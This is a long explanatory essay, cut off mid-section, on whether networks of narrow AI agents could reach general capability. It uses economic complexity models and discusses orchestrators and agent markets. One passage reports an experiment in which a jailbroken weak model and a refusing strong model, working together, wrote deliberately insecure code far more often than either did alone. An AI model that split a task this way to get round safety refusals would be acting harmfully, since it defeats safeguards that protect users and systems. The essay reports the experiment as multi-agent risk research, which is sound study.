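# Can general capability emerge from networks of individually narrow AI agents?

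## The question and where it comes from

Some AI researchers ask whether many AI agents, each good at only a few kinds of task, could together do nearly everything that people do, including work that nobody planned for. Economies already combine limited skills in a similar way. No one person could make a modern airliner, but specialists who cast turbine blades, write flight-control software, certify wings or finance factories make airliners together by passing parts, instructions and money to one another.

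An AI agent is a program in which an AI model works through a task in several steps, usually with tools such as a search engine or a place to run code. Most agents today use a large language model, which is trained on an enormous amount of text and can attempt almost any task a user can describe. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that could perform any task people routinely perform. People discussing AGI mostly picture a single system that one company trains, tests and releases. The alternative is that general capability comes from exchanges between many less capable systems, none of which has it alone.

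### What "narrow" and "general" mean

A narrow agent is an AI system that performs well on only a small range of the tasks in question, such as one that can extract revenue figures from company filings but do little else. An agent network is a set of agents that pass outputs, requests or payments to one another. For example, the filings agent might send its figures to another agent that charts them.

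General capability means competence across most kinds of cognitive task that people do. It has two parts, and a network can have one without the other. Coverage is the share of a wide, known range of tasks that the network can complete. For example, a network that completes 900 of the 1,000 office tasks on a list has 90% coverage of that list. Adaptability is a network's ability to become competent at kinds of task for which it has no ready specialist. A network with an expert agent for every existing tax code has excellent coverage of tax work, but it would need adaptability to file returns for a new tax based on a principle that no country had used before.

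Writers on the subject often mean only one of these. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) is concerned with coverage. It proposes that an "archipelago" of millions of specialised modules, one reading retinal scans, another parsing legal documents, would be genuine general intelligence even with no organising principle behind it. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) also favours societies of specialists, but it cites a definition of intelligence as the capacity to handle uncertainty and acquire skills for tasks outside one's training. A fixed set of modules would not meet that definition, however many it contained.

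A network is hard to bound when tests of its individual members aren't enough to list in advance the tasks it can complete. If every task reaches the right agent, the network can complete at least every task that some member can complete alone. It may also complete tasks that no member can, because they require two agents' skills in combination. (*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms, uses the term "mosaic intelligence" for a team whose combined skills no single member has.) But the network may also fail at tasks that a member could complete alone, because messages between agents go astray.

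*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes an experiment by Jones and colleagues. They paired a strong language model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one whose safeguards they had broken. When asked to write code with a deliberate security hole, each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time. The pair succeeded 43% of the time when the work was split between them, so testing only the individual models would have badly underestimated what they could do together.

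### Where narrowness comes from

An agent can be narrow because of its training, its tools, its memory or its permissions. A model trained only to predict the shapes of proteins cannot draft a contract. A language model with no web access cannot report this morning's prices, and one with no record of last month's meeting cannot follow up on it. An accounts agent that may read invoices but not pay them is narrow by its owner's choice. Only training limits the model itself, so without the other restrictions the same model may be able to do another agent's job as well.

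This matters because many agents that developers call specialists are general language models in a narrow role. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which argues for teams of specialised models, describes specialisation as ranging from different prompting strategies to "even different base models". A "legal reviewer" and a "programmer" can therefore be the same model with different instructions.

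Suppose that five such agents, all running the same model in different roles, write a program that a single copy had failed to write. This would show that organisation helps general agents, perhaps by giving them more computing time or letting one copy catch another's mistakes, but not that narrow agents are enough. A general model acting as tester can notice that the specification makes no sense and send it back, whereas an agent that can only run tests will run them and report a pass. The doubt is even stronger for the orchestrator, the agent that splits the task, assigns the parts and assembles the results, because it may be supplying all the generality by itself. An experiment can show that narrow agents are enough only if it establishes what each agent, including the orchestrator, can do outside its role. The security-hole experiment does not meet this standard either, because both agents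 were general language models that differed partly in skill and partly in willingness.

### From Minsky to emergent capabilities

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave the idea its best-known early form in his book *The Society of Mind* (1986). He described a mind as a large collection of small, unintelligent processes, which he called agents. A child's "builder" agent stacks blocks by activating simpler agents that find a block, grasp it and put it down. Minsky wanted to explain how one mind works, and his agents were much simpler than any AI system today.

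K. Eric Drexler applied the idea to something more like an industry than a single mind. In a 2019 report he described Comprehensive AI Services, a world in which very high capability comes from coordinating many bounded services, each with its own task. He thought such a world would be easier to keep safe than one with a single all-purpose agent. His services included the development of new services, which would make the system adaptable as well as broad. But this shifts the difficulty to the services that do the developing, because a service that can develop any other service is hardly narrow.

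Hammond and colleagues examined the question as a risk in February 2025. They define emergent behaviours as those that a whole exhibits but none of its parts exhibits when viewed individually. Their main example combines three narrow systems that respectively plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise chemicals. The combined system might design dangerous compounds through repeated testing and revision, which would be far beyond the ability of any of the three alone. They compare this to a standard machine learning technique in which a short-sighted "actor" and a passive "critic" together form an algorithm capable of long-term planning.

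In a footnote, they acknowledge that they know of no example of collective agency among advanced agents, such as those built on language models, and no example of collective agency that poses an obvious risk. They do know of simpler cases, including a swarm of small robots that builds large structures with no central control. The footnote makes a narrow claim, because they define collective agency to include goals as well as capabilities, and they distinguish emergence from mere accumulation, which is how they classify the 43% result. A network could gain a great deal of coverage by accumulation alone and never count as an agent in their sense.

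In August 2025, *The gathering swarm*, a post by Gharbawi on a blog for Bank of England staff, suggested that AGI might arise from a "constellation" of agents, each specialised in narrow tasks, through bottom-up processes like those in ant colonies and brains. Gharbawi gives AutoGPT as one example of what such frameworks can already do. But AutoGPT ran a general language model in a loop, so it is weak support for a claim about narrow agents. He also grants that his examples lack the agency that general intelligence would need.

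### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Tomašev, Franklin and three colleagues at Google DeepMind gave the fullest statement of this idea in *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025). Their "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that general capability may first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone. The agents would give each task to whichever member had the best skill or tool for it. If no member was good enough, they would break the task up, restate it or work on it together.

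Their worked example is a financial analysis report. An orchestrator sends one agent to search for market news and company filings, a second to extract the revenue and income figures, and a third to run code that finds the trends. The orchestrator then writes the summary. Together they produce an analysis that none of them could produce alone. The example explains clearly how skills compose, but it is outdated as evidence that networks can do things single systems cannot, since one good language model with a search tool, a document parser and somewhere to run code can now do all four jobs.

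The paper gives an economic reason why specialists would persist even as general models improve. For the vast majority of tasks, a frontier model (one of the most capable on the market) costs more than its extra quality is worth, so businesses buy something cheaper that is good enough. Even if frontier models become much cheaper, a model tuned to a single job may still cost slightly less. This demand sustains a large number of specialists, and progress then consists largely of better routers, the programs that send each task to a suitable agent. On this view, AGI is a "state of affairs" in a mature economy of agents.

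This is a good argument that specialists will survive, but it gives much less support to the idea that they would be generally capable together. A company that sends its routine work to cheap agents can keep one frontier model for everything those agents cannot handle, and in that case the general capability comes from the frontier model.

The paper's account of coordination contains a related tension. Tomašev and colleagues count it as an advantage that digital agents may be copies of one base model, which makes them less likely to work against each other. But copies have complementary skills only if something other than training makes them different. The paper suggests this could be scaffolding, the surrounding program that sets an agent's instructions, tools and order of steps. Scaffolding for one field tends to make an agent worse at others, which produces specialists in practice. The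 underlying model has not become narrow, though, and different scaffolding would restore the agent's other abilities.

The hypothesis also requires agents to be able to find and use one another. Tomašev and colleagues give communication standards a large role in this. They name the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, a Google standard for messages between agents. They think the spread of such standards may matter as much as the growth of the agents' own skills. That seems plausible for coverage, because a skill adds nothing to a network if other agents can't find or call it. It is less clear for adaptability, because a narrow agent may receive a request in a shared format and still be unable to handle it if it is unlike the ones it was built to handle.

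How soon general capability emerges depends on transaction costs, the expense and trouble of deploying agents and connecting them. If these stay high, the network stays sparse and general capability comes late or not at all. Tomašev and colleagues draw on the history of electricity and information technology, where firms first had to reorganise and measured productivity dipped before it rose. If standards bring the cost of connection close to zero, the danger they expect is that adoption will outpace safety measures. General capability could emerge gradually, as skills accumulate, or suddenly, if someone introduces a much better orchestrator into a network whose members already have the skills. They also allow for a network with no orchestrator, in which agents borrow or buy skills from one another directly, and for one that hires people for narrow jobs while the agents control the objectives.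 Because there might be no clear moment when general capability arrives, they propose monitoring what groups of agents can routinely do that no member can do alone.

### How general single models are in late 2026

The word "first" in the hypothesis depends on the premise that no single model is close to general capability. Tomašev and colleagues describe current models' skills as patchy because the same model may reason at doctoral level on a hard problem and make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. They add that most models have a time horizon below three hours on software tasks. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and others at the evaluation organisation METR defined a model's time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 they estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the leading model, had a time horizon of around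 50 minutes.

The three-hour figure was soon out of date. At the start of January 2026, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, cited a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Two months later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported about 12 hours for its successor. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the benchmark had nearly run out of tasks hard enough to tell strong models apart. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models were still improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities were getting harder to measure. Most models may still fall below three hours if one counts all the small and cheap ones, but a claim about what comes first depends on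 the best model.

Models that can complete long tasks are not necessarily capable across a broad range of tasks, and their performance is still uneven on work that is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at evaluation design, however. METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below" a year ago. At the research group Epoch AI, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the group's own work. None of them met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

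OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's coding agents affect its own research. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents finish 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). The 46% success rate implies a horizon of about three hours, close to the figure Tomašev and colleagues give, and it comes from work that was not designed as a benchmark.

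Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses a stricter standard of 80% success and finds that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times longer than OpenAI's in-house figure for matched models and 41 times longer than Google's. Some of that gap may be an artefact, and Naam discusses the objections that some in-house tasks may be impossible for anyone and that Anthropic, which has released less data, may be well ahead. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial improvement on checkable tasks but, with some uncertainty, unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

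So the premise still holds only in part. Single models remain uneven, but they are already broad, and they are improving fast enough that one could well reach general capability before any network of narrow agents does. Starting from that order of events, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) examines what might happen when agents that are each already general form firms and markets, and treats this as a possible route to superintelligence. Others still expect organisation to matter on the way to general capability. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that systems which split tasks among agents with different strengths suit the variety of real work better than increasingly large single models do.

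The early arrival of general single models would not settle the separate question of whether narrow parts can make a general whole, and narrow agents would still exist. Tomašev and colleagues base part of their economic case on dispersed knowledge, and that part does not depend on models being weak. A hospital's agent may read patient records that a bank's agent may not, however capable the model underlying both. Many small models will also stay in use because they are cheaper. What networks of these narrow agents can do depends first on how separate skills combine.

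## How separate skills multiply what a group can do

To explain why some countries make far more kinds of goods than others, economists use a simple model of how separate skills combine. In 2000, Cameroon, Chile and the Netherlands each had about 15 million people. Of the 772 kinds of goods in a standard trade classification, Cameroon exported 91, Chile 487 and the Netherlands 745. The Dutch goods were also rarer. On average, 41 other countries exported each of them, compared with 87 for Cameroon's. Hausmann and Hidalgo (2011), in *The Network Structure of Economic Output*, attribute both differences to how complete each country's set of skills is.

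### The capability model

Hidalgo and Hausmann had introduced the idea two years earlier in *The Building Blocks of Economic Complexity* (2009). They compared a country to a child's bucket of Lego and a product to a Lego model. The child can build any model whose pieces are all in the bucket. The pieces stand for component capabilities, the separate skills or inputs that a product requires. Shoe and circuit-board factories both need accountants, but only the shoe factory needs leather tanners and only the circuit-board factory needs photo-engravers. Infrastructure, regulations and postal services also count if a country cannot import them.

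In the model, each country has some capabilities and each product requires some. A country makes every product for which it has all the required capabilities, and no others. Nobody can observe capabilities directly, so Hausmann and Hidalgo assign them at random. A country has any given capability with probability r, and a product requires it with probability q.

Suppose that N capabilities exist and a country holds k of them, so that it lacks N − k. A product is within reach if it requires none of the missing ones. The chance that it does without any particular capability is 1 − q. Requirements are independent of one another, so the chance that it does without all the missing ones is

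(1 − q)^(N − k).

Over a large number of products, this is the share that the country can make. Only the number of missing capabilities appears in the exponent. (The published formula is slightly different, (1 − q + qk/N)^N, because it treats the country's holdings as random draws that average k instead of as a fixed set. The two give similar results.)

In a world with 100 capabilities and a q of 0.1, the average product needs ten capabilities. A country with 50 capabilities can make about 0.5% of all products. With 60 it can make 1.5%, with 90 it can make 35%, and with all 100 it can make everything. A country with half the capabilities can make so few products because a product that needs ten has less than one chance in a thousand of needing only those the country has. The products it can make are mostly simple ones that need five capabilities on average.

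### The quiescence trap

Each new capability multiplies the number of products a country can make by the same factor, 1/(1 − q), which is about 1.11 in this example. The gain is therefore small when the country can make few products. If the world has 10,000 products, the 51st capability lets a country make about 6 more, and the hundredth adds 1,000. Hausmann and Hidalgo call the flat early part of this curve the quiescence trap. A country with few capabilities has almost no use for one more, so nobody there has much reason to acquire it.

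In their example of a world with 50 capabilities, where the average product needs 30, the large gains come later than they suggest. They write that a country with five capabilities gains nothing from one or two more, while a country with 40 or more gains a great deal from each. By the formula above, however, a country with 40 can still make only about 0.01% of products. A country with 47 can make 6%, and the last three capabilities add the other 94%.

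Hausmann and Hidalgo show that the curve bends upward for any mix of simple and demanding products, as long as the capabilities that countries hold are unrelated to the ones that products require. A country that holds a fraction f of all capabilities has roughly an f^x chance of being able to make a product that requires x of them, and f^x bends upward whenever x is two or more. If every product needed exactly one capability, a country's range of products would grow in a straight line.

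In an agent network, tasks take the place of products, and k is the number of skills that the members hold between them. If the same arithmetic applies, developers could add skills at a steady rate for years and see little change in coverage before it rises quickly. In the 100-skill example, coverage is 12% with 80 skills and does not pass 50% until the 94th is added.

There would be earlier signs of it, however. Coverage grows by 11% with each added skill, so it forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Tracking how many of each task's requirements the network held would also show steady progress, although a count of completed tasks would show almost nothing until near the end.

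Connecting networks can have the same effect as adding skills. Suppose two separate networks each have 50 of the 100 skills, so each covers 0.5% of tasks. If their skills overlap at random, joining them gives a network with about 75 skills and 7% coverage. If they have no skills in common, the joint network covers every task, although no agent has improved. The security-hole experiment described earlier is a very small example of this, since one model supplied the skill and the other the willingness.

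### Inferring capabilities from exports

Most of the evidence comes from export records, which classify products the same way for most countries. Researchers usually count a country as specialised in a product if the product makes up at least as large a share of the country's exports as it does of world trade. Economists call the ratio of these two shares revealed comparative advantage.

Export records leave out services and goods made and used in the same country. Bustos, Gomez and colleagues (2012), in *The Dynamics of Nestedness Predicts the Evolution of Industrial Ecosystems*, therefore also used the tax records of nearly 900,000 Chilean firms, which include both. In both datasets, places with few industries tend to have the ones found almost everywhere, while places with many industries have those and the rare ones too. The capability model predicts this, because a place with few capabilities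 can make only products that require few, and most other places can make those too.

The economic complexity index (ECI) is an attempt to infer a country's capabilities from the products it exports. Counting products is not enough. Malaysia and Pakistan each exported 104 products with a comparative advantage in Hidalgo and Hausmann's data, but an average of 18 countries exported each of Malaysia's products, compared with 27.5 for Pakistan's. This suggests that Malaysia's products required more capabilities.

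The index accounts for such differences by defining a country's complexity as the average complexity of the products it specialises in, and a product's complexity as the average complexity of the countries that specialise in it. Giving every country the same score would satisfy both definitions but wouldn't distinguish between countries. The ECI is therefore the next solution, the second eigenvector of a matrix recording how similar countries' specialisations are. In the 2024 ranking that Chacua and Hartog (2026) reproduce in *Complexity*, Japan comes first with a score of 1.69, followed by Switzerland and Taiwan, and Chad comes last of 146 countries with −3.52.

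Hidalgo and Hausmann partly checked whether their measures track real skills by using US labour statistics to count the occupations that go into each product. They found that more diversified countries export products that use more occupations. The check assumes that every country makes a product the way American firms do, and it covers only capabilities that show up as job titles.

### How well the index predicts growth

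Most of the support for the index comes from its link to later economic growth. Hidalgo and Hausmann found that countries whose exports were more complex than their income would suggest tended to grow faster between 1985 and 2005. The result also held for ten-year and five-year periods, and their measures predicted growth better than standard measures of export concentration. Chacua and Hartog give the examples of China, Vietnam and Poland, which had much higher complexity in the early 2000s than their income implied and then grew for a long time. *Across Time and (Product) Space* (2025), which estimates capabilities with a different model, also reports a positive relationship between the ECI and average growth over 20 years.

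The relationship disappears over short periods. *The Software Complexity of Nations* (2024) found that neither the trade index nor a software-based version significantly predicted growth between 2020 and 2023. This is weak evidence against the index, because the period included the pandemic rebound and a country's complexity changes slowly.

A comparison with a rival index called fitness, in which the least competitive countries that export a product limit how complex it can be rated, is more worrying. *Nestedness in complex networks* (Mariani, Ren and colleagues, 2019) reviews research that tested how predictably countries develop from a given level of income and a given score. Fitness gave the most predictable results, while the ECI showed no regular pattern. The review also describes a World Bank comparison in which growth forecasts based on fitness were better than the International Monetary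 Fund's for countries in the predictable range and about equally good for all countries together.

Even a perfect growth record would not confirm the formula for how skills multiply. Complex exports might predict growth because they are a sign of good schools, good government or experienced firms, whether or not range rises steeply as the last capabilities arrive. (Schooling and the rule of law do not seem to be the whole story, since Hausmann and Hidalgo found correlations of only 0.13 and 0.22 between their complexity measures and these two variables.)

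If capabilities matter, they should also affect what a country makes next, because a new product is easier to add if it shares requirements with existing ones. Researchers measure this "relatedness" by how often countries export two products together. Stojkoski and Hidalgo (2025), in *Optimizing Economic Complexity*, tested it on countries entering new products. Relatedness in 2012 explained 14% of the variation in how specialised countries were in 2022. Specialisation in the same product in 2012 and 2017 explained 46%, and adding relatedness raised that figure by less than one percentage point. Most of the predictive power therefore comes from earlier specialisation, but this doesn't refute the model, because earlier specialisation may itself reflect capabilities.

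Stojkoski and Hidalgo also show that a product's complexity score can change a lot for reasons unrelated to how hard it is to make. Between 1962 and 2016, fully assembled cars fell from 17th to 208th in complexity among 817 activities. They fell because Thailand, Morocco, Turkey and other middle- and lower-income countries had started exporting them, not because cars had become simpler.

### Fitting the model to the data

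Hausmann and Hidalgo tested the model more directly by looking for values of r, q and N that reproduce the pattern of world exports. They first required the model to fill the same share of the country-product table as the data. They then matched the tendency of diversified countries to export rarer products, but many combinations of values fitted about equally well. To narrow these down, they matched how often countries export pairs of products together. The best fits had 65 to 80 capabilities, and the average country held 80–90% of them.

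In one dataset, the best-fitting model has 80 capabilities, and the average product requires about 14 of them. The average country has 87% of the capabilities but specialises in only about one product in seven. These estimates imply a strong "quiescence trap", in which countries with few capabilities gain little from adding another.

The model fits except in one respect: countries differ much more in how many products they export than it implies. Hausmann and Hidalgo could reproduce the spread by giving each country its own value of r, but as they acknowledge, this adds so many parameters that a better fit is unsurprising. The figure of 65 to 80 is also a poor guide to how many skills exist, in economies or anywhere else, because the model counts any group of inputs that can substitute for one another as one capability and treats every capability as equally likely to be required.

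### Complexity is not the same as diversity

For years the index had no derivation from a model of production. Hidalgo and Stojkoski (2025), in *The Theory of Economic Complexity*, supply one, starting with a world that has only one capability. A country has it with probability r, an activity requires it with probability q, and output is proportional to

1 − q(1 − r),

which is one minus the probability that the activity requires the capability and the country lacks it.

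Suppose one country has an r of 0.9 and another an r of 0.5. In a demanding activity with a q of 0.8, their outputs are 0.92 and 0.60. In an easy one with a q of 0.2, they are 0.98 and 0.90. The stronger country is better at both activities, but its lead is much larger in the demanding one. Revealed comparative advantage measures relative specialisation, so the stronger country counts as specialised only in the demanding activity (with a ratio of 1.08, against 0.93 for the easy one), and the weaker country only in the easy one.

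Hidalgo and Stojkoski prove this in general. In the one-capability world, a country is specialised in an activity if r and q are both above their averages or both below them. The countries therefore fall into two groups with opposite specialisations, and the ECI is +1 for every country in the high-capability group and −1 for every country in the other. A country with exactly average r counts as specialised in every activity, which makes it the most diverse country. Its ECI is zero, which correctly places it between the two groups.

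With more capabilities, they had to use simulation. In a world of 100 economies, 1,000 activities and ten capabilities, the ECI rose steadily with r, but the number of activities in which an economy specialised peaked at an r of about 0.8 and then fell. They therefore distinguish complexity from diversity. The rise and fall in the number of activities fits earlier evidence that countries diversify as they grow richer and later specialise again. The index still worked when they assigned 60% of each capability level at random, but it stopped working when the random share reached about two thirds.

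van Dam and Frenken (2019), in *Variety, Complexity and Economic Development*, explain the fall in diversity differently. In their model, rich countries stop making their simplest products because rising wages make imports cheaper. Both explanations imply that what a country specialises in is an imperfect guide to what it could make. In the one-capability model, the strongest country has the highest output in every activity, even while it counts as specialised in fewer of them than an average country.

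This weakens the 2011 calibration, which assumed that comparative advantage showed which products a country had the capabilities to make. The problem may be smaller than it sounds, because in the simulations the number of specialisations became an almost perfect guide to capability once there were 60 capabilities, close to the calibration's 65 to 80. Developers of agent networks can easily avoid the problem by giving a network the tasks and seeing which ones it completes.

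### From countries to agents

Developers can also test each agent's skills directly. Economists can't do this for a country's capabilities, so they use the Economic Complexity Index (ECI) as a proxy. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025), which models how countries accumulate capabilities, relies on the ECI, so its estimates depend on how good a proxy the index is. Even with direct testing, developers still have to decide what counts as one skill. "Can write Python" might be one component capability for a task that needs a short script and twenty for a task that needs a database.

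The curve depends heavily on how tasks draw on skills. The worked example gave every task the same q, so the number of skills per task followed a binomial distribution, with most tasks close to the average. Bustos and colleagues compared this binomial version with a uniform one, in which the number of capabilities each country holds and the number each product requires are spread evenly over a wide range. They measured nestedness, which is how far the products of less diversified countries are subsets of those of more diversified ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. The real export data scored 71, and randomised data that kept roughly the same number of exports for each country and product scored 35. Both versions of the model were more nested than the randomised data, but only the uniform version matched the real data.

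The table applies this to agents. In the second column, every task has a q of 0.1. In the third, q is spread evenly between 0 and 0.2 across tasks. In the fourth, the skills belong to ten separate fields, each task requires all ten skills of one field, and developers finish one field before starting the next. The average task needs ten skills in all three columns.

| Skills held, out of 100 | Coverage, same q for every task | Coverage, q varies | Coverage, ten separate fields |
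|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 10% | 50% |
| 60 | 1.5% | 12% | 60% |
| 80 | 12% | 24% | 80% |
| 90 | 35% | 42% | 90% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With half the skills, a network can do between 0.5% and 50% of all tasks, depending on the version. In the uniform version, coverage still grows faster as skills are added, but a half-complete network can do a tenth of all tasks because many tasks are easy. With separate fields there is no trap, because developers choose skills that go together, which breaks the condition that the skills held be unrelated to the skills required. Real work probably lies somewhere in between. Hidalgo and Stojkoski reproduced the known pattern of links between research fields by letting each field share capabilities with only a few neighbours. To reproduce the pattern for exports, they had to assume that countries strong in one capability are strong in most others.

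Trade data cannot show which version is right, even for countries. Mariani and colleagues describe another model that also produces realistic nestedness, in which a few capabilities are useful for many products and most are useful for few. If agents' skills are like that, a network that acquired the most useful ones first would become broad much earlier than the basic formula implies. Breadth also depends on how many skills each task needs. If the average task needed only two of the 100 skills, a network with half of them could do 36% of tasks.

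A country also has an advantage over a network of narrow agents because its people can learn. Hausmann and Hidalgo note that entrepreneurs who try to make a new product find out which capabilities are missing and do something about it. For example, a textile firm that wants to make medical fabric can send its staff on a course. In a network of fixed specialists, a missing skill stays missing until a developer supplies it. Export data therefore reflect learning as well as the combination of existing skills, so they probably overstate what combination alone can do.

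The formula describes coverage, but it also implies a limited kind of adaptability. A network with nearly all the existing skills could do most new tasks that only combine those skills in new ways. Coverage can fall sharply, however, when tasks begin to require new skills. Suppose a network has all 100 skills, and then ten new ones appear, each of which a task requires with probability 0.1. Coverage falls from 100% to 35%, although the network can still do everything it could do before.

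This model of skills predicts a large gain from adding specialists even when a general model supplies most of the generality. Suppose that a general model has 90 of the skills and ten specialists each have one of the remaining ten. The general model alone covers 35% of tasks and the whole network covers 100%, so an experiment would show that adding the specialists nearly tripled performance. Without the general model, the specialists would cover less than 0.01% of tasks.

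### When skills can be combined

In the calculations so far, a group can use any combination of its skills without extra effort, and every combination is useful. Van Dam and Frenken relax the second assumption. If every subset of n capabilities made a product, there would be 2^n products. They suppose instead that a combination of s capabilities is viable with probability ρ^s, so longer combinations are less likely to work. The expected number of products is then (1 + ρ)^n, which still grows exponentially but can grow much more slowly. With a ρ of 0.1, each new capability increases the expected number of products by 10% instead of doubling it.

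Their formula is closely related to the one for the share of products within reach. If ρ equals q/(1 − q), each new capability increases a country's range by the same proportion in both. But the share formula has a fixed list of possible products, so the share can't exceed 100%, whereas the list in theirs keeps growing with the capabilities.

Neither formula accounts for the difficulty of combining compatible skills. Hausmann and Hidalgo leave out prices, quantities and profits and assume that a country makes everything it can. In a network of agents, every handover takes time and tokens and may introduce errors, and the chance that all the handovers succeed falls as their number grows. These problems matter most where the model predicts the largest gains. In the 100-skill example, the tasks that the 51st skill adds need six skills on average, while those that the hundredth adds need eleven.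 Because the last few skills mostly add tasks that combine many skills, a network that handles long combinations badly may never benefit from those last skills.

A network of narrow agents can therefore cover a wide range of tasks only if it has nearly all the skills those tasks require and its agents can combine the skills they have. How many skills it can lack depends on the tasks. If they are like those in the basic example, a network that lacks ten of a hundred skills will be unable to do about two thirds of all tasks.

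## How tasks are divided and passed to the right agent

A network can have every skill a task requires and still fail if no agent works out what the parts of the task are and gets each one to a member that can do it. In the financial report example from Tomašev and colleagues, an orchestrator directs three other agents, one that searches, one that reads documents and one that runs code. Suppose a client asks these four whether a retailer's profits are likely to last.

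### One report, four agents

The orchestrator first splits the request into tasks. It must identify that the report needs recent news, company filings, figures from those filings and an analysis of trends, and that the figures must come before the analysis. If it omits the retailer's debts, the report will mislead the client even if the other three agents do their work perfectly. Those agents are unlikely to detect the omission, because each has seen only its own part of the job.

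Next, the orchestrator has to find a suitable agent for each part, which requires accurate descriptions of what each agent can do, how reliably and at what price. A developer's description may be a poor guide, since an agent advertised as reading financial documents might manage neat tables but not scanned pages. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) instead ran each model on ten sample tasks, then had another model write the description from the transcripts and results. Ten tasks is a small sample, but it may still reveal common failures.

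Besides the right file, the document agent needs to know which company, financial year and currency the client means, and whether to report figures for the whole group or for one division. If one of these details is missing, it may return a plausible number that answers a different question. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) let agents' instructions change by trial and error on questions about company filings. The filings specialist's instructions came to require the exact company, type of filing and financial period, and included a warning against confusing totals with figures for one segment.

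Standard message formats help more with calls that fail outright than with calls that return wrong answers. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (Yuan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which every result has a status code for success, an unreadable request, a crash or a timeout, so the orchestrator can retry a failed call. A wrong revenue figure would still be marked as a success.

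Finally, the orchestrator assembles the report, and it needs to know where each piece came from. If the news covers the calendar year but the revenue figures cover a year ending in June, the summary might blame a fall in sales on something that happened afterwards. Noticing this mistake takes much of the knowledge needed to write the report without other agents, so assembly may be harder to give to a narrow agent than assigning the tasks.

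### Orchestrators, directories and markets

A central orchestrator has access to the request, the progress so far and the list of agents, so it can change the plan when a step fails. But everything passes through it, and it must compare more agent descriptions as the network grows. Qi and colleagues therefore consider it a bottleneck and a single point of failure.

Agents can also look each other up and make requests directly. If the code agent finds that some revenue is in yen, it can search a directory for a currency agent without going back to the orchestrator. Under the Agent2Agent standard, agents publish "cards" that list their skills, which makes this kind of search possible. No agent has to understand the whole task, but each has to recognise which skills it lacks, and none is responsible for noticing that the debts are missing.

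Direct requests between agents also become harder to manage as networks grow. Fifty agents form 1,225 possible pairs, but linking each agent to a separate orchestrator takes only 50 connections. *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (Dang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) argues that letting agents choose their own collaborators scales poorly for similar reasons. It mentions that densely linked networks of 50 agents can take up to ten hours to write a few hundred lines of code.

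In a market, agents bid for work. *Agent Exchange* (2025) outlines a platform, modelled on online advertising exchanges, that would broadcast a user's request, collect bids and hold an auction. This could work better than a central list if agents have information about their own suitability that the list leaves out.

Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, use a simple model to show how much such knowledge could be worth. Suppose that completing a task is worth 10. A weak agent costs 1 to run and can do 40% of tasks, while a strong one costs 5 and can do 80%, independently of the first. Always using the strong agent gains 3 on average (0.8 × 10 − 5), and so does always using the weak one. Running both gains 2.8. But if each agent knows in advance whether it can do a particular task, the weak agent takes every task it can do, the strong agent takes those that only it can do, and neither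 wastes money on the rest. The average gain is then

0.4 × (10 − 1) + 0.6 × 0.8 × (10 − 5) = 6,

which is twice that of the best fixed rule. An orchestrator with the same information could do equally well, so the market's advantage depends on agents knowing more about themselves than the orchestrator does.

The language models that Fradkin and Krishnan tested were poor at predicting their own performance. Six models forecast their chances of success on 93 software repair tasks. Their success rates were all between 75% and 81%, but their average forecasts ranged from 61% to 93%. Gemini 3 Pro predicted it would use about 1,800 tokens (the units of text that models process) per task but used about 56,000.

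Fradkin and Krishnan then let the six models bid for 50 of the tasks. The market solved 23, partly because Gemini was overconfident and won too often. A central router, a single model that assigned tasks to the same six workers, solved 27. When each bidder was given its own past record, the market solved 28. These differences may be due to chance, since an earlier run of the original market solved 29. The models' poor forecasts are stronger evidence, and suggest that an agent's track record is more useful than its own predictions.

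Markets have more trouble with errors that many agents share. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) considers agents that shop on people's behalf. The agents' mistakes do not distort prices if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. If the agents share a bias, prices may stop reflecting what people want. The same problem could affect a network of copies of one model, because the copies would tend to misjudge the same tasks.

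Hadfield and Koh also note that some limits on the size of human firms, such as slow communication and people's dislike of work, may not apply to AI agents. If so, central orchestration might work on a much larger scale among agents than among people.

### The Economy of Minds experiment

Qi and colleagues, mainly from Harvard and MIT, built a market in which agents don't have to forecast their own success. Every agent runs the same language model with two sets of instructions, one for deciding whether the agent is needed, given the current state of the work, and one for doing the work. Each agent also has a fixed bid and a balance of virtual money.

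At every step, the agents that consider themselves relevant enter an auction. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted just before it, or to the system if it is the first to act. When the task ends, the last agent to act receives the reward for the result.

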